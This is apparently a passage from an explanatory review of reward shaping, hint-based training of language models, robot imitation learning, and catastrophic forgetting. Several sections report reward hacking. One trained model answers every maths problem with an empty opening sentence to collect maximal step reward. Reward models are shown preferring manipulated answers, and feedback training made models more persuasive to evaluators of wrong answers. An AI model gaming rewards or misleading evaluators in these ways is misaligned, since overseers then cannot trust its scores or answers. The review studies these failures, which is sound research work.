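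These people never saw a dog exploit their praise, so they had no chance to correct it. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a dog that learned from their responses. Some dogs treated the responses as reward to maximise, and others treated them as evidence about which action the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house. The first kind walked back and forth collecting praise, and their trainers did not reduce the praise. The dogs that were best at planning for reward received slightly more praise for steps along the way.

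Ho and colleagues also found some evidence that the net reward for a loop can fade. When a dog followed a script and performed perfectly for seven days, people gradually praised it less, and by the end the average total reward for the six-step loop was no longer significantly above zero. This may not help an agent that has already found a loop, because it never performs well enough for people to start praising it less.

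People who receive feedback also seem to interpret it as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they communicated something. So the problem is more a mismatch between what the trainer means by praise and how the agent uses it than how often the trainer gives it. Agents trained with methods such as policy shaping, which treat praise as evidence that an action is right, should be able to receive it at every step without learning to go in circles.

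### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. In their method, known as potential-based shaping, a designer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ. A move from situation *s* to situation *s′* then earns an extra reward, *F*, on top of the task's own:

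F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the docking robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the dock, which is −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the dock. If γ is 1, stepping from A to B still earns 1 point, but stepping back now costs 1 point, so a round trip earns nothing. If γ is 0.99, the step forward earns 1.01 and the step back costs 0.98. These amounts look slightly generous, but the discounting exactly compensates. Over *T* moves, all the potentials in between cancel out, and the discounted total is:

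γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Starting from B, the agent therefore earns 1 point of extra reward by docking. It also earns 1 point by circling forever, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The shaping favours neither choice, so the 10 points for docking make it the better one. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, adding any other kind of reward for moves can make a worse policy look best.

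The trainers in these experiments did not follow this rule, which would have required them to penalize a learner for retreating by exactly as much as they rewarded it for advancing. Had the responses in Ho and colleagues' experiment done so, the undiscounted total for the six-step loop would have been 0 rather than +1.20. The people who praised any step onto the path broke the rule most clearly, since a dog could earn praise in both directions. Trainers also give less praise for the same step as the learner improves, whereas the potential in this formula depends only on the situation. They would also need to know the agent's discount factor to get the amounts exactly right.

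Potential-based shaping can speed up learning when there is already a task reward, but it can't replace one. Following the rule therefore wouldn't be enough for an agent that gets all its reward from the trainer. Without the 10 points for docking, the robot would earn 1 point whether it docked or circled, so its reward wouldn't favor docking.

Another option is to start with a flawed reward and correct it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose asking people which of two attempts is better, one by the agent and one by a reference policy, and then learning a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that had scored too highly. This suits loops well, because people can see that finishing a race is better than circling the checkpoints without working out how the points add up.

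### Rewarding only the result

A simpler way to avoid loops is to reward only reaching the goal. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, one training program gave simulated dogs a large reward for entering the house correctly and punished them for entering the garden or walking backwards. All kinds of simulated dog eventually learned the task. A second program also praised correct steps along the way, but it worked well mainly for dogs that treated feedback as evidence.

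Rewarding the goal worked better in this comparison partly because the house was only four steps away, so a dog could easily reach it by accident. In harder tasks, an agent may never earn the reward, as happened in the first brain-signal study when the robot arm had no brain signals to learn from.

An experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests that whether to reward near misses depends on what the agent can already do. Rewarding near misses helped a small language model that could rarely produce the target film quotation. But when they first taught the same model to produce the quotation 14% of the time, the yes/no reward raised this to 98.7%, and the reward for near misses did worse. They suspect that near misses earned so much reward that the model had too little incentive to get the quotation exactly right. An engineer might therefore begin by rewarding near misses and stop once the agent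 succeeds fairly often.

### Step scores for language models

A language model can exploit step-level rewards without going in a loop. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They did one run with each of two process reward models. Neither run added up the step scores, so the language model couldn't get more reward just by writing more steps.

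A process reward model from Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, and its last estimate served as the reward. Training raised the reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain survived rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to have come mostly from correct reasoning.

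The other process reward model, from Qwen, looks for the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest score of any step in the solution. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is almost the reverse of the docking robot's problem. Each extra step increases the reward when it is the sum of many positive scores, but when the reward is the lowest score, another step can never raise it and may lower it, so the safest response is one that doesn't begin to solve the problem.

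These problems were very hard for such a small model, so an outcome reward might not have raised its accuracy either. But their difficulty doesn't explain why an empty sentence earned full marks. Step rewards worked far better on Clay and colleagues' single AIME problem, where the judge had specific intermediate results to look for. The rewards also grew exponentially with each one, so the model earned much more reward by continuing than by stopping early.

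### Final judgements can mislead too

Models also exploit rewards for whole answers. Clay and colleagues' yes/no reward checked only whether the quotation appeared somewhere in the output, so they added a length penalty to stop the model from writing at length until the quotation appeared. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight reward models that score complete answers. Each model compared good answers with answers designed to exploit it, and preferred the good ones in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. On a type of manipulation called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, much worse than guessing. Larger models were not reliably better.

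Human evaluators can also be misled. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes research in which training on human feedback made language models more persuasive, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The final answers themselves misled the evaluators, so judging only the final result would not have prevented this.

Outcome rewards still have the advantage that an agent can collect them only once per attempt, at the end. They are also hard to exploit when a program can check the result exactly, as with a numerical answer. The survey lists several methods that combine outcome and step rewards. One of them, Posterior-GRPO, is for writing code and makes the reward for good reasoning depend on the result of running the code. This should stop a model from relying on partial credit, but a model that can't yet write working code, and so needs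 the step rewards most, may then get little help from them.

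## Do agents fail when the help they trained with is removed?

Language models that trained with hints usually don't fail without them. In most experiments so far, they did better on unaided tests than models that never had hints. Models that got hints too early or too often did worse than models whose hints were rationed, and in one experiment constant hints cancelled the whole benefit. These experiments are the closest that research on agents comes to the guidance hypothesis, because a hint is part of the model's input.

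### When every attempt fails

Engineers give hints mainly because of a weakness in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer *i* is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

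Here r̄ is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

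If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of a group with both right and wrong answers is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

For hard problems the chance is roughly *Gp*, so the model will learn something from a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts in about one in 125 groups. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced no right answers to 40% of its training problems during a whole GRPO run. For a Qwen model already trained extensively in mathematics, the figure was 1.3%. The model could also make more attempts, but it would need nearly 700 to have an even chance of solving a one-in-a-thousand problem at least once.

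In GRPO, if a hint raises the chance of success from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures rises from 8% to 83%. A hint that gives the answer away is useless because every attempt succeeds, and the advantages are zero, just as they are when every attempt fails. This limits how much help is worth giving, whether or not the model comes to depend on it.

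### Practising with the hint, testing without it

After a model solves a problem with a hint, engineers can train it to produce that answer either when it sees the question and the hint together or when it sees the question alone. Keeping the hint worked better in both studies that compared the two, even though the hint is absent at test time. Liao and colleagues' model averaged 59.2% on unaided mathematics tests when the hint stayed in the training input, and 56.5% when it was removed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, found a similar gap, with 50.9% when the hint stayed and 47.3% when it was removed.

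They attribute this to instability. GRPO limits each update using the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. An answer that was likely with the hint may be very unlikely without it, so if only one of the two probabilities is computed with the hint, the ratio swings widely and the limit blocks much of the learning.

Engineers usually train the model on questions with hints and test it on questions without them. Training with hints can improve the model's unaided answers only because the same parameters produce answers with and without hints, and the update doesn't guarantee this improvement. For example, if every hint contains a plan, the model could get better at carrying out plans without getting better at making them.

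Much of the skill carries over. Liao and colleagues' models, trained with hints but tested without them, beat plain GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points on average across three models. In *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model rewrite geometry problems that included pictures whenever a smaller model was learning little from them. The smaller model then answered 59.1% of the ordinary test problems correctly, compared with 55.4% after plain GRPO. Both studies compared training with help to training without it, so they don't show how much better the models would have done with less help, or with help at a different time.

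### Letting the model try alone first

Scaf-GRPO varied when the help began. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned reference solutions into three kinds of hint: a relevant concept, an outline of a plan, and concrete steps. When all of a model's attempts at a problem failed, the program offered these hints a little at a time, from the most abstract to the most concrete. It stopped at the first success and replaced one of the failed attempts with the successful hinted answer.

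In the full method, the model got no hints for the first 15% of training. A Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven tests taken without hints. When hints were available from the start of training, the average was 46.2%, still slightly better than the 45.2% from plain GRPO.

| Share of training before hints begin | Average unaided score |
|---|---|
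| 0% | 46.2% |
| 5% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 50.0% |
| 15% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 49.5% |
| 100% (plain GRPO) | 45.2% |

The drop looks less certain in the individual tests. About four-fifths of it comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, on which the model with early hints solved eight fewer problems in total. The model answered each problem only once, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could have changed the gap considerably. But the scores rise and fall smoothly with the delay, and a smaller model also scored lower with early hints (38.7%) than with later ones (41.5%), so early hints probably did some harm.

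It is less clear that dependence caused the harm. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that many early failures are superficial, such as an answer in the wrong format, and that a model given hints for these won't learn to fix them on its own. That is plausible, but they did not report how well the finished models did with hints, so we can't tell how much each one lost when the hints were removed. Early hints may instead have been a poor use of practice on problems the model was about to solve anyway.

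The evidence that models learn to succeed without the hints has a similar problem. In the first 300 training steps, a small Qwen model had 2,670 "graduations" with the hint-based method and 1,123 with plain GRPO. But with hints, a graduation meant going from success with hints to success without them, while under plain GRPO it meant going from complete failure to success. Those are different events, so the ratio between the counts doesn't mean much.

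The schedule is also the reverse of fading. Unlike a beginner on a ski simulator, the Qwen model could already solve some problems at the start of training, and GRPO let it learn from those without help.

### How much did the model rely on the hint?

A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" leaves most of the work to the model, while one that writes out the factors does the important step for it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, HiLL, a second language model writes the hints and learns to write better ones during training. It writes hints only for questions that the first model got wrong in all eight attempts. For each question, it is given the reference solution and one failed attempt, and it writes four hints. The first model then makes eight new attempts with each hint.

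For an answer τ to question *q* with hint *h*, they define hint reliance as:

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

This is zero if the model was equally likely to write the answer without the hint, and large if the answer was much more likely with it. HiLL averages ρ over the correct answers. Let p_h be the chance of success with the hint and *p* the chance without it. The probability of any correct answer is the chance of success multiplied by that answer's share of the successes. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the hinted and unhinted probabilities, then averaging, gives:

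ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes which correct answers the model tends to write. It is zero if the mix stays the same and can never be negative, so:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose a hint raises success to 60% on each of two questions. On the first, the model succeeds 6% of the time without the hint, and the KL is 0.5. Reliance is then log(10) + 0.5, or about 2.8, and the bound guarantees unaided success of only about 3.6%. On the second, the model succeeds 30% of the time without the hint, and the KL is 0.1. Reliance is then about 0.79, and the bound guarantees unaided success of about 27%.

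In both cases the bound is lower than the model's actual unaided success rate, as it always is unless the KL is zero. The bound is still useful when unaided successes are too rare to count, because a program can calculate ρ from the hinted answers alone by scoring each one with and without the hint. But the bound describes only the current policy and doesn't predict how much the unaided policy will improve after training on those answers. A hint that raised success from almost nothing would have high reliance, even though the model could learn a great deal from training on the hinted answers.

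Low reliance can also just mean a weak hint. If ρ is zero, the bound says that the model does at least as well alone, so the hint hasn't helped. HiLL therefore rewards a hint for two things at once:

reward = [1 − p_h^G − (1 − p_h)^G] · exp(−ρ̂ / 0.3)

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group, and the second penalizes reliance. ρ̂ is an estimate of reliance divided by the length of the answer, so that long answers don't look more reliant merely because they contain more tokens. (HiLL treats a negative estimate as zero.)

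This adjustment leaves the penalty only very loosely connected to the guarantee. For a 1,000-token answer with the first question's reliance of 2.8, ρ̂ is 0.0028, and the hint loses less than 1% of its reward. It would lose half only at a total reliance of about 208, where the bound guarantees essentially nothing. The penalty may still be a sensible way to rank hints, but support for that has to come from the experiments, not the theorem.

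Those results are fairly encouraging. All the scores below are averages on mathematics tests without hints.

| Training method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The methods ranked in the same order on the average of two tests outside mathematics. HiLL also took about 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step as plain GRPO, so it had the advantage of considerably more computing time.

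The middle row, for the model trained without the penalty, is the most informative about dependence. That model's reliance on hints climbed steadily during training, yet it still did better alone than the model that had never had a hint. Reliance and skill can therefore grow together. The penalty seems to have helped further, although it also made the hints shorter and weaker. On one geometry question, the success rate was 13% with an 18-word hint from HiLL and 38% with a 108-word hint written without the penalty. A rule favouring short hints might have worked nearly as well, but Xia and colleagues did not test one.

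### Rationing and withdrawing hints

Three other methods limit hints in different ways. In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a strong model monitors a smaller one's training and revises its hints every ten steps. In the main experiment, the smaller model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it away. The hints were general strategies for each type of task. For each type, at most half of the groups of attempts included a hint, and the strong model was told to start withdrawing a hint once the smaller model succeeded more than half the time without it.

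PieceHint withdraws hints on a fixed schedule. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model split each reference solution into pieces and score them by difficulty and importance. The hardest problems began with the most valuable pieces as hints. Each time the model being trained had practised a problem a set number of times, PieceHint removed the least valuable remaining piece, until the model had to solve the problem alone.

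In SAGE, a method by Liao and colleagues, the model writes its own hints from the reference solution, at three levels of detail. It tries every problem without a hint first and moves up a level only if all its attempts fail. SAGE has no schedule for withdrawing hints, but fewer problems needed them as the model improved, so the help faded by itself, much as it does under bandwidth feedback.

Each study compared rationed help with constant help, and all the tests were without hints.

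| Method | Constant hints | Rationed hints | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScaffold (household tasks) | 86.0% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| PieceHint (mathematics) | 60.8% | 62.6% | Lower than rationed |
| SAGE (very hard mathematics) | 58.3% | 59.2% | Lower than either |

Constant hints led to lower scores than rationed hints every time, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. On the household tasks, the gap was large enough to cancel the benefit of hints, and the model with constant hints did about as well as one that had never had any. The difference of 0.7 points between those two models amounts to one game in 140.

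The content of the hints mattered at least as much as how often they appeared. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced their teacher's hints with a fixed set published by other researchers, the score fell to 78.6%. When they let the teacher use new hints without first testing them on spare tasks, it fell to 79.8%. Both scores are well below the score with good hints given constantly.

Constant hints may have done more harm on the household tasks for a few reasons, though none of the studies tested them directly. The model saw the same strategy in every household task of a given type, so it could rely on the text being there, whereas the mathematics hints differed from problem to problem. Even the version of PieceHint without withdrawal gave no hints on easier problems, so that model still had some unaided practice. The SAGE comparison used 4,500 problems that the model had never solved during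 earlier training, where hints could help most.

### One hint, followed through training

The records of one AutoScaffold run show the model becoming dependent on the teacher's help and then less so. At step 30, the model was bad at tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. It kept typing a command that the game rejected and never switched the lamp on. The teacher wrote a hint explaining how to use the lamp.

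Over the next ten steps, the model succeeded in 67% of attempts at these tasks with the hint and 4% without it. This is one of the clearest cases of dependence in this research, though the percentages probably come from a few games, since only eight lamp games had included a hint in the previous ten steps. By the end of those ten steps, unaided success on a separate set of lamp tasks had risen from 19.6% to 34.7%. The teacher removed the hint three updates after writing it because it no longer helped.

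The gain can't all be due to the new hint. Unaided success at cleaning tasks rose even more over the same period, from 21.6% to 47.4%, although the teacher had not changed the hint for those tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. But the model was still getting the old cleaning hint in almost half of its groups, so these results don't show how much it would have improved if it had trained without hints.

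Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a better comparison, using copies of the model saved at several points between steps 20 and 80. From each point, they continued training for 20 steps with the revised hints, the old hints or no hints. The revised hints gave the best results from every starting point. Since the three runs from each point began with identical copies, this is good evidence that the revised hints sped up learning, at least over 20 steps.

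Hints weren't always withdrawn steadily. In one run on household tasks, the teacher gave hints often at first and hardly ever by step 80, then brought them back for tasks with two objects, which were still difficult for the model. In mathematics, where the hints were the opening sections of reference solutions, the average problem came with 28.7% of its solution at the start, 33.7% at step 100 and 26.7% at the end. The model still scored 62.4% on unaided tests, compared with 60.4% for a model that had trained for far longer without hints. A model can therefore learn to work alone while many of its practice problems still come with help. It may be enough that some problems come without hints, or that the hints leave the model enough of the solution to work out.

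### Rescuing a robot

People can also help a robot by taking over when it gets into trouble. But if they always step in early, the robot gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes. The simulated teacher that undid a robot arm's bad moves caused the same problem.

Robots that learn by copying demonstrations have the same problem. A skilled operator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. Suppose a robot arm has a 5% chance of getting each of its 20 moves wrong. If it can recover immediately, it will make one wrong move per attempt on average. If its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position where it gets every later move wrong, it will average almost eight. As long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of an attempt doubles the number of wrong moves if the robot can recover, and roughly quadruples it if the robot can't.

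Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a solution in 2011 called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts, using its current policy for at least some of the moves.
2. An expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy on the whole collection.

The expert now labels the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to, so the robot learns how to recover from them. Ross and colleagues proved that the performance lost to errors then grows in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake with limited further loss. On-policy distillation gives language models similar practice, because a teacher model scores answers that the student model wrote.

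People find labelling awkward because it's hard to say how they would steer a robot when they can't feel it respond. In HG-DAgger, a variant that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person takes control whenever they think it necessary and then hands it back, and the robot learns from what they did in between. In each takeover, the person starts from a situation the robot got into and shows it a way out, which the undo teacher never does. But an operator who takes over at the first sign of trouble will only show the robot how to recover from small mistakes.

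Robots can become independent even when people take over from them during training. In 2024, Luo, Xu and colleagues combined demonstrations, takeovers and reinforcement learning to train real robots on tasks such as precise assembly. The robots reached near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training, and operators took over less and less as the robots improved.

However, a falling number of takeovers is weak evidence by itself that a robot can work without help. Operators may step in less because they are tired or have become more tolerant, just as people who train agents with buttons often give less feedback over time. The success rate during training can also overstate the robot's ability, because it includes attempts that the operator rescued. If a robot succeeds in 95% of attempts and the operator steps in during 10% of them, its success rate without help could be as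 low as 85%. To measure that rate, the operator has to run the robot without stepping in, even when it is about to fail.

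## Does sparse feedback protect what an agent already knows?

An agent that has learned to work without help can still lose that skill when engineers later train it on something else. Sparse feedback alone probably doesn't prevent this. Language models usually keep more of their earlier skills when they learn from one verdict per answer than when they learn to copy answers token by token. But a model that learns from verdicts also writes its own answers, and experiments that separate this effect from the effect of sparse feedback have had conflicting results. How far training moves the model from its starting point seems to matter more than how often it gets feedback.

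Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it with two numbers:

gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy on it before

drop = average over other tasks of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

Neither number means much alone, since a model that learned nothing would also forget nothing. The average can also hide damage. If a model loses 30 points on one of six older tasks and none on the rest, its average drop is only 5 points. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that new training can weaken a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy.

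### Copying answers or earning rewards

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model usually trains on answers written by someone else. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers, so the model gets a correction on every token. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of the model's own answers, can work with a single right-or-wrong reward per answer.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six tests of older skills, such as common sense and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method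 achieved between new and old skills, so one badly chosen setting can't explain the result. As the new skill improved, the older scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, a much larger Llama model wrote the answers, and a program kept only the correct ones. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop means the other tasks improved slightly.

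| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

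On the arithmetic puzzles, both models learned more from GRPO than from SFT and got no worse at other tasks, so learning less can't explain GRPO's small drop. Instruction following is weaker evidence, because the models gained more from SFT there. Some of the losses from SFT were extreme. On a test of conversation, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, none after SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO.

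### How far has the model moved?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original policy π₀ and the trained policy π, measured on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The sum covers every possible answer *y*. It is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave.

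Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B. The model in the second row of the table earns a reward for any right answer. The model in the third row copies answers that all use method B.

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Rewarded for any right answer | 71.25% | 23.75% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Copies method B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.47 |

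Both trained models are right 95% of the time, but the one that copied has moved about ten times as far from where it began. The rewarded model keeps its original preference for A because both methods earn the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one.

One test used a small network that labeled images of digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as correct for an even image. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the parameter changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

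Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Their test was demanding because it pooled tasks with KL values from 0.4 to more than 1,200. But they also found exceptions within a single task. Their smallest Llama model forgot more after one kind of SFT on general knowledge than after another, despite moving less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that distance alone can't explain forgetting, because two methods can move a model equally far while correcting it in different situations.

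### Density or the model's own answers?

SFT and GRPO differ both in how dense their feedback is and in whether the model trains on its own answers (on-policy training). Combining these two properties gives four kinds of method.

| | The model's own answers | Someone else's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on every token | On-policy distillation, self-distillation | SFT |
| Feedback on whole answers | GRPO | SimPO |

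SimPO trains a model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and in the *RL's Razor* experiments other models supplied the wrong answers. If dense feedback causes forgetting, models trained with either method in the top row should forget more, while those trained with either method in the left column should forget less if on-policy training protects old skills.

On science questions, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A version of reinforcement learning that only reinforced right answers caused about as little as GRPO. This version's update has the same form as SFT's, raising the probability of every token in a correct answer. The main difference is that the model generated the answer itself, so the result favours the on-policy explanation.

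The separation isn't complete, though. When a model writes an answer and a program marks it right, the program supplies at most one bit of information. Someone else's answer can supply new information in every token, even if it is only labeled "right" or "wrong". Training on other people's answers therefore often gives the model more information per answer as well.

Chen and colleagues came closer to varying only the source of the answers. In one version of SFT, the model wrote answers once, before training, and then trained on the correct ones for two passes. In another, it wrote new answers before each pass. Both versions trained on every token, but the first caused severe forgetting and the second caused little or none.

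The severe forgetting is hard to explain with the theory in *RL's Razor*, which implies that a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target to its starting point. Yet the smallest Llama model dropped 34.6 points after training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, so training evidently moved it well past that target. A learning rate one-tenth as high reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

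Another result from *RL's Razor* counts against both simple explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a fresh model on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This training was dense and off-policy, so either explanation would predict heavy forgetting, yet the new model kept its old skills as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the digit task, SFT on labels from the closest successful policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. What the feedback teaches can therefore matter more than its density or who wrote the answers.

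### Dense feedback on a model's own answers

In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token of the student's own answer. This feedback is both dense and on-policy, so it can separate the two explanations. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its input, such as a worked example. Self-distillation should cause roughly as much forgetting as SFT if density is the cause, and roughly as little as GRPO if on-policy training is enough to prevent it.

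The early results favoured on-policy training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT its earlier skills declined as soon as it started a new task. On tool use, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats for the teacher given a worked example and 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT. Self-distillation still caused some forgetting, and training took about four times as long as SFT.

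These experiments show that dense feedback needn't cause severe forgetting, but they did not include GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, a method related to the one in these experiments. In training on programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. SFT on the same teacher's answers learned less and forgot more.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they taught a model mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. SDPO raised the score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

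Both methods were on-policy, so this looks like evidence against dense feedback, although SDPO also had ten times GRPO's learning rate and used four times as many questions per update. Results were also mixed after training on a single task, programming: SDPO scored much higher than GRPO on competition mathematics (49.6% against 33.5%) but slightly lower on graduate-level science questions (60.3% against 62.6%).

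A comparison within SDPO comes closer to varying only the density of feedback. Wang and colleagues usually scored only the final response, but in some runs they also scored the model's reasoning. Scoring the reasoning changed the model's parameters more and made it lose earlier skills sooner. In single-task training, it helped with tool use, where the reasoning was short and structured, but hurt performance in mathematics and science. Long reasoning contains repetition, formatting habits and false starts, so scoring it adds more feedback, but that feedback is less reliable.

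Wang and colleagues also suggest how dense feedback could cause forgetting. A teacher that has seen one solution may score tokens from that solution's method higher throughout an answer, whereas a right-or-wrong reward can't favour one correct method over another. They prove that following such a teacher moves a model at least as far from its starting point as the closest policy with the same success rate. Any extra distance depends on the teacher's preferences. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that results on both new and earlier tasks vary with what the teacher sees.

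### The learning rate

The most carefully controlled comparison held feedback density constant. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) had teachers score every token of an answer and varied only whether the student or the teacher had written it. Students that wrote their own answers forgot no less than the others, so on-policy training did not protect old skills in this comparison.

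The learning rate made a much bigger difference. For Llama students with 1 billion parameters, average scores on seven older tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. With one way of matching the teacher's scores, students learned the new tasks about equally well at either rate.

This means that on-policy training isn't always what protects old skills, and it is a reason to take the tenfold difference in *Denser ≠ Better* seriously. It doesn't refute the earlier studies, because the teachers came from the same model families as their students, so their answers may have been closer to the students' own than most SFT data is. A fair test of density would use the same model, the same self-written answers and a range of learning rates for each method, then compare forgetting at equal gains on the new task.

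Engineers can also reduce forgetting without changing the feedback. *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that replay, which means mixing in some of the original training data, allows a high learning rate without much forgetting, although a model with too little capacity will still forget some of what it knew.

### Reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy because models may already have been trained on similar material. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five recent image tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The first column of the table shows average accuracy on each task immediately after the model learned it.

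| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

GRPO still lost a lot, though only about half as much as SFT. Simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest a reason. The simulations represented old and new skills as two peaks in a probability distribution, and reinforcement learning began to damage the old peak when the new one was far from anything the model already did, as it may be for unfamiliar tasks.

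CPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, also uses reinforcement learning. After each task, it identifies the parameters that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. GSPO, a similar method without this penalty, fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, so sparse rewards alone did not prevent substantial forgetting.

Luo and colleagues also argue that *RL's Razor* measures distance in the wrong place. A model could behave almost as before on the new task and very differently on an old one. They prove a limit based on the old task instead:

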